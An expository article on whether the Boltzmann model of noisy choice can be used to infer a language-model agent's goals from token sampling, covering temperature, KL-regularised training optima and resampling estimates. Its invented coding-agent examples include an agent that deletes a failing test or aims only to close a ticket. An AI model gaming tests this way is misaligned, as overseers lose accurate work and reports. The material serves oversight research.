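# Token sampling in language-model agents and the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice

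## What a language-model agent samples and what the Boltzmann model assumes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and adds it to the text. A language-model agent is a language model with tools, which it uses by writing commands that a program carries out. People who deploy or study these agents often want to infer an agent's goal from its log.

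Psychologists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) have long described imperfect choosers with a rule called Boltzmann rationality, which is also the usual rule for inferring an agent's goals from its choices. Under this rule, an agent usually takes the best option, sometimes a worse one, and rarely a much worse one. Token sampling and Boltzmann rationality use the same formula, the softmax, and each has a parameter named after temperature. Whether Boltzmann rationality fits language-model agents depends on what goes into the formula in each case, so the shared formula alone does not show that it fits.

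### One step of a coding agent

For example, a coding agent might have to fix a function that leaves out the last item when it adds up an invoice. The bug makes one test fail. The agent can run the tests or edit a file.

Before the first step, the agent's context (the text that the network takes in) holds its instructions, a description of the two tools and the bug report. From this context the network computes a logit, a raw score with no fixed unit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

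P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the decoding temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose only three tokens have any real chance: "run" and "edit", which begin the two tool calls, and "The", which begins a sentence of commentary. With invented logits of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
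|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 4 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| edit | 3 | 0.119 | 0.260 | 0.331 |
| The | 1 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

The ranking is the same in every column. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 as T falls towards zero, and that the distribution approaches uniform as T grows. It also shows that dividing logits by T gives the same result as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Someone whose logs contain the full token probabilities but no logits can therefore still calculate how another temperature would have changed the probabilities for a single draw.

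If the draw gives "run", the software appends it to the context and the network computes new logits. The next token is now nearly certain to be "_tests", followed by an opening bracket and the pieces of a file name. T applies again at each draw. After perhaps a dozen draws, the text forms a complete tool call, which is one action. The program around the model then stops sampling and runs the tests. The test runner's output (fourteen passes, one failure and a line number) goes into the context, and the second step begins. The full record of these steps, with the agent's text, its actions and their outputs, is a trajectory.

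Many agents also write out their reasoning before they call a tool. They sample these tokens in the same way, so a single action may follow several hundred draws. The temperature setting T affects an agent's behaviour only by changing which token comes next.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The goal-inference rule starts from a different description of the same agent. There is a state s, which is whatever about the situation bears on what to do: the code as it stands, the tests that have failed so far. There is a set of available actions. And for any goal that the agent might have, each action has a value Q(s,a). The rule is

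P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the agent could take in s.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) defines Q in the standard way, as the expected reward from taking action a now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. This assumption is slightly odd, because under the Boltzmann model the agent could make a mistake at the very next step. But it makes Q depend only on the task and the goal, so an analyst can compute it without knowing how error-prone the agent is.

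β, the inverse temperature, stands for how reliably the agent picks better actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the range: at zero the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the agent always takes the best action. In between, only differences in value matter, because the odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in Q). With β = 1, an action that is one unit better is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival, and an action that is five units better is about 148 times as likely.

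The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent knows the value of each action and makes mistakes only when choosing among them. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) points out that the probability of an action in this model depends only on its true value, not on how hard it would be for the agent to work out that value.

Papers name the Boltzmann parameter inconsistently, so before using a fitted value from the literature, it is worth checking whether a larger number means a more or a less reliable agent. Ho and colleagues divide the values by their parameter and call it an inverse temperature. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) multiplies the values by β and calls it a temperature. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also calls β a temperature, but puts a minus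 sign in front of it because its Q is a cost.

### From an action to a goal

The rule gives the probability of an action if the goal is known. Bayes' rule turns that round:

P(goal | action, state) ∝ P(action | state, goal) × P(goal | state)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the analyst assigned to the goal before seeing the action. Inverse planning is this method of working backwards from behaviour to the goal that would have made it likely. Inverse reinforcement learning is the version that infers a reward function.

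Suppose the coding agent's goal is either to repair the bug or to close the ticket as fast as possible, whether or not the invoice adds up. Running the tests first is the better move if the goal is to repair the bug, because the failure shows where to look, but it wastes a step if the goal is to close the ticket. We can illustrate this with invented numbers and β set to 1.

| Goal | Q of running the tests | Q of editing at once | P(run the tests) |
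|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the bug | 8 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Close the ticket | 5 | 6 | 0.27 |

In the log, the agent ran the tests. With even prior odds, the probability that its goal is to repair the bug is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. Further actions update this probability in the same way. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies the method to animated characters whose goals a viewer has to guess. It starts from a uniform prior, updates the probability of each hypothesis after every observed action, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

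The probability of the repair goal depends heavily on β. With the same values and log, it is 0.54 when β is 0.1 and 0.95 when β is 3. A low β means the agent chooses carelessly, so its actions are weak evidence of what it wants. An analyst therefore needs a way to set β before inferring much from the log. For a language-model agent, the sampling temperature in the configuration file appears to provide one.

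### Where the model comes from

The softmax form goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If the coding agent favours running the tests over editing by three to one, adding a search tool should not change that ratio. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that Luce's original characterisation rests on this axiom and requires choice data for every possible set of options, which few experiments can supply. Luce's rule gives each option a positive weight and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to that weight. The Boltzmann model uses exp(βQ) as the weight. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) has since derived this form for reinforcement learning from axioms of the same family.

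Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the rule to explain how people infer each other's goals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the destination. An inverse-planning model with softmax choice predicted the ratings closely. The best-fitting version allowed the alien to change its goal along the way, with β = 2 and a 0.25 chance of a change after each action. This is good evidence about how observers infer goals, but not about how agents choose, because the researchers had set the dots' paths.

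In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They wanted to infer what the drivers cared about in a route, but could not assume that every driver always took the best one. They propose applying a softmax to whole routes, but for comparison they also tested the per-action rule, which they credit to work from 2007. On trips held back for testing, the per-action rule's most likely route shared 77.3% of its distance with the route the driver had taken, against 72.4% for a method that predicted the fastest route. The rule therefore helps to predict real choices, though only modestly on this measure.

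The Boltzmann model is popular largely because it is convenient. If an analyst assumed perfect choice, a single wasted action would have probability zero under the true goal, and the inference would rule that goal out permanently. The model's softmax rule gives every mistake some probability, but makes worse mistakes less likely. The computation is also easy when the list of goals is short. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from descriptions of behaviour in ordinary language, scores every candidate goal against the observed actions and normalises the scores, which gives an exact answer. The paper describes the rule as covering non-systematic deviations from the best action, which excludes an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

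### The two formulas side by side

| | Token sampling | Boltzmann-rational model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an option | exp(logit / T) | exp(β × Q) |
| Option | one token | one action |
| Given | the context, all the text so far | the state of the task |
| Score | logit, which the network computes | value, which the analyst computes for a supposed goal |
| Parameter | T, which somebody sets before the run | β, which the analyst fits or assumes |

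The shared vocabulary comes from physics, where the probability of a state in a Boltzmann distribution falls exponentially with its energy. Mattei and Loureiro explain that in a language model, a token's energy is its logit with the sign reversed. In the Boltzmann-rational model, energy is negative value. The two uses of the formula began with different purposes. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox's 1958 test of whether predicted probabilities matched how often events happened, while Luce, a year later, was writing about choice.

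Suppose someone ignores the history and treats the two columns of the table as interchangeable. The coding agent ran at T = 0.2, so they set β = 1/T = 5. Given the single test run in the log, the probability of the repair goal is then above 0.99. This probability is meaningful only if four conditions hold.

1. Logits must be values. For a given goal, the logit of each option must equal its Q, give or take a constant that is the same for every option in that state (a shared constant cancels in the softmax). If running the tests is two units better than editing, its logit must be two units higher.

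2. Tokens must be actions. The Boltzmann model makes one draw among actions. The agent makes a dozen draws or several hundred, each among tokens, and the chain of draws has to give the same probabilities over actions as the single draw would.

3. T must equal 1/β. Say that the logits are k times the values, plus the constant. Then β is k/T, and it matches 1/T only if k is 1. At a single temperature an analyst can always arrange this, because the unit of value is free: as Pitis notes, choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. The real demand is that k stay the same from one state to the next and when the user changes T, so that doubling T halves β everywhere.

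4. Errors must be independent, given the state. Ho and colleagues compute the probability of a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities of its actions, which is legitimate if the agent's choice at each step depends only on the current state. A slip at step three must then make a slip at step four neither more nor less likely, once the analyst has taken into account what the first slip did to the code. With β at 1, one test run shifted the odds towards the repair goal by a factor of about 3.3. Ten actions that were each as telling would, multiplied together, shift them by a factor of roughly 140,000.

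## Checking whether the model's logits measure the value of actions

If the coding agent's logits measured the value of actions, a higher logit for "run" than for "edit" would mean that running the tests does more for the agent's goal than editing. Whether the logits measure value depends on how the developers trained the network. Developers usually pretrain a network on a large body of text, then use reinforcement learning, scoring the network's own responses and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring ones.

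### Logits after pretraining

Pretraining teaches the network to predict existing text by raising the probability of each token that came next. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as minimising the divergence between the network's distribution and the distribution of the training text. A pretrained logit is therefore an estimate of the token's log-probability in such text, plus a constant that all the tokens share. If a patch follows most bug reports in the training text, "edit" gets a high logit after a bug report, even if half of those patches failed. "Thanks for reporting this" also gets a high probability, although writing it doesn't fix the bug.

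Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe token generation as a decision process in which each token is an action and only the reward is missing. Training only on examples, without scoring the outcomes, amounts to copying. According to *Q-SFT* (2024), learning values is so different from predicting tokens that a pretrained model must first be modified, for example by adding an output layer with newly initialized weights.

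A network can accurately copy the choices of the people who wrote its training text and still have logits that don't measure their values, because the text has many authors. If a single programmer had written everything and had chosen by the Boltzmann rule, a perfect copy of her would have logits equal to β times her values, plus a constant. But suppose half the authors always run the tests first and the other half always edit at once. If the context gives no clue about which kind of author is writing, the network learns a probability of 0.5 for each action. Reading its logits as values would then imply that the two actions are equally good, although every author thought one was better.

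### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning gives the Boltzmann reading a much better case. Developers score each response y to a prompt x with a reward r(x,y). They want high rewards, but they often also want the network to stay close to a reference model, usually a copy of the network from before this stage. So they maximise

E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the network's distribution over responses, and π_ref is the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The KL coefficient λ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference model.

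We can find the best possible π in four steps.

1. Put both terms under one average: E[r − λ log(π/π_ref)].
2. Write r as λ log exp(r/λ), which turns the average into −λ E[log(π / (π_ref exp(r/λ)))].
3. The quantity π_ref exp(r/λ) does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*. The objective is now λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the remaining KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

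The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

This is a Boltzmann distribution over whole responses, with 1/λ in place of β and π_ref as an extra weight. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead splits the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness and a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the second bonus would cancel and leave the plain Boltzmann rule.

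Real reference models favour some actions over others, and this bias persists through training. Suppose the reference model runs the tests first with probability 0.3 and edits at once with probability 0.7. Training gives a reward of 1 for running the tests first and 0 for editing at once, with λ = 2. The weights are 0.3 × exp(0.5) and 0.7, so the ideal trained agent runs the tests first with probability 0.41. It still edits at once more often than not, even though training has reached its exact optimum and the reward favours running the tests first. An analyst who applied the plain Boltzmann rule to the agent's log would wrongly infer that the reward favours editing at once.

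### Soft values for single tokens

The derivation so far concerns whole responses, but logits score single tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the optimum looks like one token at a time. If s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with a added, then

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / λ)

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′)

V*(s) is λ log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ), summed over all tokens, and it is zero once the response has ended. The probability of each token, exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/λ), is then exactly the softmax of a language model at T = 1, with logits equal to Q*/λ. Q* and V* are soft values. In the standard Boltzmann model, Q is the value of an action if the agent makes the best choice at every later step, whereas V* averages over all possible continuations and gives the better ones more weight. Q* also includes the reference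 model's log-probability for the current token and, through V*, for every token after it.

When the reward comes only at the end, these equations simplify so that the optimal probability of a token is proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/λ) over the ways the reference model might finish the text. As an example that ignores the test runner's replies, suppose that a working fix earns 1, anything else earns 0, and λ is 0.5. The reference model would reach a working fix 60% of the time after "run" and 20% of the time after "edit". The two averages are 4.83 and 2.28, so ideal training raises the logit of "run" by 0.75 relative to "edit". If "edit" was ahead by 1 in the reference model, it is still ahead by 0.25. The logits therefore still rank the worse token first, even though the change in them measures value correctly.

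So someone with both models' token probabilities should look at λ log(π/π_ref). At the optimum, this equals the token's reward plus the change in V* that the token causes. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with direct preference optimisation to summarise Reddit posts. This method trains on pairs of better and worse responses and has the same optimum. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k and a management position. The log-ratio changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. The demonstration is encouraging, but it is qualitative and covers only a few examples.

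The same paper also tested whether more probable text is better. The researchers generated summaries by beam search, which keeps several likely partial texts and extends them all. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries over the reference summaries 10–15% more often than with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the results got worse. The researchers take this as a sign of over-optimisation, which suggests that more probable text is better only over a limited range.

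The derivation assumes that choosing a token determines the next state. This is true while the agent is writing, but not when it calls a tool, because the test runner's output depends on the code. For an agent, V*(s′) has to be averaged over the outputs the tool might return.

### How far trained models are from the optimum

The last two subsections describe a perfectly trained network. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent π*. They also mention that in one set of experiments, expected reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which their theory does not explain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the Bayesian result as a limiting case that only suggests what happens in practice. It adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the network has drifted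 a set distance, and it expresses doubt that the formal result holds for early stopping.

A coding agent's reward is often binary, because the tests either pass or fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can represent the reference model but not the ideal target, in which every response is valid. If the KL coefficient is small enough, any gain in the share of valid responses outweighs closeness to the reference model. The paper predicts qualitatively that the optimiser will then drift towards a network that produces a narrow set of valid responses.

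*ARMOR* (2026) supports the same conclusion with measurements of the KL divergence in both directions as the penalty coefficient was raised. The divergence from the trained network to the reference, which training penalises, fell sharply. The reverse divergence, which is large when the network has dropped responses that the reference model would give, fell much more slowly. At the exact optimum, a heavy enough penalty would shrink both at about the same rate. The difference therefore suggests that these networks had lost whole lines of reasoning that π* would have kept.

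The way training assigns credit is also a problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that every token in a response then receives the same credit. If the agent ran the tests, wrote a pointless comment and fixed the bug, training raises the probability of the comment's tokens along with the rest. These errors average out with enough samples, but the method never checks the value of a single token.

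Some recipes, such as the GRPO objective in *A Brief Overview*, have no KL term, while *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps a penalty towards a fixed reference model. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, a KL coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave clearly lower accuracy than the paper's own method, because it held the network too close to the base model. However, in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and the error rate rose as training went on. Those models were trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

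Without the KL penalty, the derivation of π* no longer applies. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal network then always gives the highest-reward response, or spreads its probability only over responses tied for the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward. A KL term can oppose this pressure but not remove it. A real network trained without the penalty still has some randomness, but the amount depends on when the developers stopped training and how large their updates were, and there is no λ from which to calculate a β.

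The reference model may change during training even when a recipe has a penalty. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* that trained from scratch penalised distance from a recent snapshot of the network itself. If each round of training reached its optimum before the snapshot changed, ten rounds with the same λ would multiply π_ref by exp(r/λ) ten times, which is equivalent to one round at λ/10. An analyst would therefore have to know the number of rounds as well as λ.

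Developers can train a model's logits to represent the values of actions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes a form of Q-learning that fits the logits to the Q-function, in a task where the model must find a path through a network of points. For most language-model agents, though, we can't assume that developers used this method.

### Why T is not a rescaled λ

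Developers set λ before training, and its effect stays in the network's weights. T affects only how tokens are later sampled, and β exists only in the analyst's model. These are easy to confuse because Korbak and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both write β for the KL coefficient, while *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses λ for the reciprocal of that coefficient.

Both T and λ seem to control how sharply the agent goes for reward, so one might expect a lower T to have the same effect as a lower λ. It does not. Treat each response as a single draw, and raise π* to the power 1/T:

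π*(y|x)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/T) × exp(r(x,y) / (λT))

The reward term behaves as if λ had become λT, but the reference model's distribution has also become sharper. We can see the difference in the earlier example, where the reference model ran the tests first with probability 0.3.

| Agent | λ | T | P(run the tests first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 1 | 0.30 |
| Trained | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
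| Trained | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Trained | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |

The last two rows have the same λT, but halving λ makes the agent more likely to take the better action, while halving T makes it less likely. The two changes have the same effect only when the reference model assigns the responses equal probability. In that case β = 1/(λT), provided that training reached the optimum and the analyst measures value in the same units as the reward. The units matter because, as Pitis notes, doubling both the learned rewards and the KL coefficient leaves the optimum unchanged. An analyst can therefore learn little from a λ in a technical report without knowing the scale of the reward.

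*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that sharpening a model's distribution is equivalent to training the model with its own log-probability as the reward. With coefficient λ, the optimum of this training is π^(1 + 1/λ), so squaring the probabilities (T = 0.5 for a single draw) is the same as training with λ = 1 to favour responses that were already likely. The paper also shows that sharpening raises the true reward to the extent that likely responses tend to be good ones. In the table, the more likely response was the worse one. Separately, ordinary temperature sampling does not produce this sharpened distribution for texts of many tokens.

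### Why a perfect fit can be empty

Checking whether the Boltzmann model fits an agent's choices is no substitute for examining how the agent was trained, because the model can be made to fit any agent that gives every action some probability. Suppose that in some state the agent runs the tests with probability 0.7, edits the code with probability 0.2 and deletes the failing test with probability 0.1. For simplicity, let each action be a single token. If we define the utility of each action as the log of its probability π, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 reproduces the agent's choice probabilities exactly, since exp(log π) is π.

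It also works at other temperatures. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to sum to 1.

| Action | P at T = 1 | Utility (log P at T = 1) | P at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.7 | −0.357 | 0.907 |
| Edit the code | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.074 |
| Delete the failing test | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.019 |

The analyst keeps the utilities from T = 1 and fits β to the new choices. Running the tests and editing differ by 1.253 in utility and by 2.506 in log-odds, so β is 2. Every other pair of actions also gives exactly 2. This fit only recovers the decoder's setting, because β = 1/T. A different agent that deletes the failing test with probability 0.7 and runs the tests with probability 0.1 also gives a perfect fit with β = 2, though it behaves as if it had a very different goal.

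Rafailov and colleagues state the token-level version of this, that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They add that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved, and that adding the same amount to every logit in a state changes the implied Q-values without changing the behaviour. Their theorem is useful for designing training methods, but it provides no evidence about a particular agent's preferences, because it would be equally true of a network with random weights.

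The Boltzmann claim is testable only when the values come from somewhere other than the choices. The analyst could start many runs from the same state, force a different first action in each group, and count how often the bug ends up fixed. (This measures the value of an action given the agent's own later mistakes, rather than perfect play.) Suppose the success rates are 0.9 after running the tests, 0.6 after editing and 0 after deleting the test. With the choice probabilities at T = 1, the first two actions imply a β of 1.253/0.3, or about 4.2, while editing and deleting imply a β of 0.693/0.6, or about 1.2. No single β fits both, so the Boltzmann model with this goal is wrong for this agent, at least in this state.

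### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

A failed fit like this could mean that the agent wants the bug fixed but makes mistakes that the Boltzmann rule does not describe, or that it wants something else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behaviour alone can settle which is true. The paper describes an agent as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour.

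The natural reply is that such a planner is silly and that we should prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is about why this does not help. The authors measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the most rewarding immediate action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else;
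- a planner that takes the least rewarding immediate action, with the negative of that reward.

Each pair is simple because a short program can build it from the behaviour. The log π utility resembles the second pair, since both copy the reward from the choices. The paper also shows that for any sensible pair, the opposite reward with an opposite planner is about equally simple. The Boltzmann rule has a similar ambiguity. For a single choice, exp(βu) equals exp((−β)(−u)), so an agent that reliably picks good options looks identical to one with the opposite utilities that reliably picks bad ones. Analysts rule out the second agent by requiring β to be positive, a reasonable assumption that does not come from the data.

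The proofs concern deterministic behaviour, but according to the paper, their set-up can also represent pseudo-random behaviour. Software sampling from a softmax is normally pseudo-random. The paper also conjectures that the explanations people find sensible are more complex than the absurd ones, because a full description of human biases would need so much detail.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. The inference about the coding agent depended on similar assumptions. The 0.77 probability that its goal was to repair the bug assumed that there were only two possible goals, that each had a given table of values, and that β was positive. More logs would not have tested the assumption about β. The analyst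 of a language-model agent has evidence beyond behaviour, such as the agent's instructions and sometimes its training reward. This evidence can support a choice of assumptions, but the analyst still has to state them.

### When the softmax rule is justified

Pitis's 2026 paper gives conditions under which the Boltzmann rule would be the right assumption to make. With at least three actions, two requirements on choice force the softmax form:

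- the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values;
- a better action always gets a higher probability.

This is because, for any three actions a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. The function that turns value differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. With only two actions, this constraint doesn't apply and any increasing function works, so the choice between running the tests and editing at once doesn't require a softmax.

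Pitis intends these requirements as advice on how an agent should choose. They aren't evidence that a given agent chooses that way, and no set of axioms of this kind determines β. The ideal KL-trained agent violates both requirements. Its odds of choosing one action over another depend on the reference model as well as on value, and in the earlier example it took the better action only 41% of the time. Pitis covers this case with a looser requirement that adds the reference model's log-odds to the difference in value. To use it, an analyst needs the reference model or a good estimate of it.

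The paper also suggests a practical check of Luce's axiom by adding or removing options and seeing whether the odds between two actions change. If software blocks one token and leaves the other logits alone, the odds between the remaining tokens stay exactly the same by arithmetic, so the result shows nothing about the agent. Adding a search tool to the coding agent's instructions is an informative test because it changes the context. The network then computes new logits for every token, and the odds between running the tests and editing may well change.

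The rule fails most clearly when options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability together and the distinct response about 9%. He proposes a nested rule that first chooses among groups of similar options and then within a group. The coding agent faces the same problem whenever it edits a file, because it can write the same repair in many ways, while the command that runs the tests has only a few forms.

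## Working out action probabilities from token probabilities

The Boltzmann rule requires the probability of each action, but the coding agent's network gives only the probability of each next token. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would carry it out, including any reasoning the agent might write first. In practice, an analyst estimates this sum by running the same step many times and counting how often the agent takes each action.

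### Grouping texts into actions

The analyst starts from one state s, which for a language model must be the exact context before the step, because the network's probabilities depend on all of it. The analyst then lists the actions, defining each by its effect on the environment. For example, the coding agent can run the invoice test by giving the file's short name or its full path, and both calls count as one action.

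Some groupings of outputs into actions depend on what the analyst is studying. Running one test file and running the whole suite can count as the same action if the question is whether the agent's goal is to repair the bug or just close the ticket, but not if the question is whether it wastes time. The analyst should choose the grouping before counting anything, since a grouping chosen afterwards can make almost any action look the most probable. Malformed calls and everything else should also have a category, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

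The probability of a text y is the product of its token probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

P(y|s) = P(y₁|s) × P(y₂|s,y₁) × P(y₃|s,y₁,y₂) × …

The probability of an action is then the sum of P(y|s) over every text in its group. The token probabilities must be those the software sampled from, after it divided the logits by T and removed any tokens below a cut-off.

Without the grouping, each wording of a repair would count as a separate option. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that counting exact strings splits the support for one solution among its many forms.

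### How a lower T can reverse the choice

Suppose every action takes a single token. The agent can edit the file with any of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.06, or run the tests with one token, with a probability of 0.40. At T = 1, it edits 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, we square each probability and rescale. Editing gets a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and running the tests gets 0.40² = 0.16, so the agent runs the tests about 82% of the time.

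| T | P(edit) | P(run the tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0 | 1 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is the one that runs the tests. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) note in *Before and After Temperature* that the top-ranked token is the same at every temperature. But the ranking of the actions does change, because each wording's probability is raised to the power 1/T before the sum. Lowering T therefore penalises an action whose probability is spread over many wordings. The odds of editing over running the tests are 10 × (0.06/0.40)^(1/T), which fall below 1 when T is less than about 0.82.

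Lowering T is a different operation from raising β. Changing a Boltzmann agent's β rescales the same values, so the best action stays the most likely one as long as β is positive. If we set β to 1 at T = 1, the choices imply that editing is worth 0.41 more than running the tests. To fit the choices at T = 0.5 with the same values, β would have to be −3.7, which describes an agent that seeks out worse actions. An analyst who requires β to be non-negative would get a best fit of zero, which describes an agent that picks at random, although this agent makes the same choice four times out of five.

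These numbers are invented, but probability also splits across wordings in real text. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) examines a logic puzzle in which a model started a sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, while "After" had 0.222 and "Now" had 0.173. The paper treats this as harmless variation in phrasing, not as doubt about the puzzle. The three openings have a combined probability of about 0.65, but greedy decoding would still choose a rival statement that had only one possible opening, with a probability of 0.3.

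### Including the reasoning

What an agent writes in its reasoning z affects what it does next, so the probability of an action is an average over everything it might have written:

P(a|s) = Σ_z P(z|s) P(a|s,z)

Here P(z|s) is the probability of a particular piece of reasoning, and P(a|s,z) is the probability of the action once that reasoning is in the context. Arzhantsev and colleagues give the same sum for the final answers of reasoning models.

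Nobody can compute this sum exactly. If each of only a hundred tokens had two plausible options, there would be about 10³⁰ pieces of reasoning to add up. But it is easy to estimate by resampling:

1. Restore the context exactly as it stood before the step.
2. Let the model write the whole step, both reasoning and tool call, with the same model version, T and cut-offs as in the original run.
3. Stop before the software carries out the call, and record which action it would have been.
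4. Repeat many times with fresh random draws, and divide the count for each action by the number of samples.

The share of samples that end in action a is an unbiased estimate of P(a|s), because each sample draws a line of reasoning from the model's distribution and then an action given that reasoning. The analyst needs to see only the actions, so this works even when a developer hides the logits or the reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the same kind of sampling to improve accuracy. Its method returns only the most common answer, whereas estimating P(a|s) requires the frequency of each action.

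Resampling the tool call with the logged reasoning z left in place isn't enough to estimate P(a|s). It estimates P(a|s,z) for a single z, because a log contains only one z per step.

### How many samples to take

If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and 100 samples, this is about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

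| 95% margin | Samples if p = 0.5 | Samples if p = 0.7 | Samples if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 323 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 897 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 8,068 | 3,458 |

If the agent writes 1,500 tokens per step, the 323 samples in the middle column come to nearly half a million tokens for a single decision.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, checked whether real resampling noise follows this rule. For two questions, they had 1,000 samples at each position in a model's reasoning and compared separate groups of these samples. The disagreement between groups fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√n (the fitted exponent was −0.49). So the ordinary formula is reliable, at least for the short multiple-choice problems they used.

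A rare action with a probability of 1% has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent never deletes the failing test in 100 samples, the analyst can conclude only that the probability of deletion is probably below about 3%.

The Boltzmann rule makes this worse because it uses log-odds, whose standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). Reducing that error to 0.1 takes about 480 samples when an action has a probability of 0.7, and about 10,000 when it has a probability of 0.99. It is therefore hard to estimate β from a decision that the agent almost always makes the same way, even though the decision itself is easy to predict.

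### Why the final token gives the wrong answer

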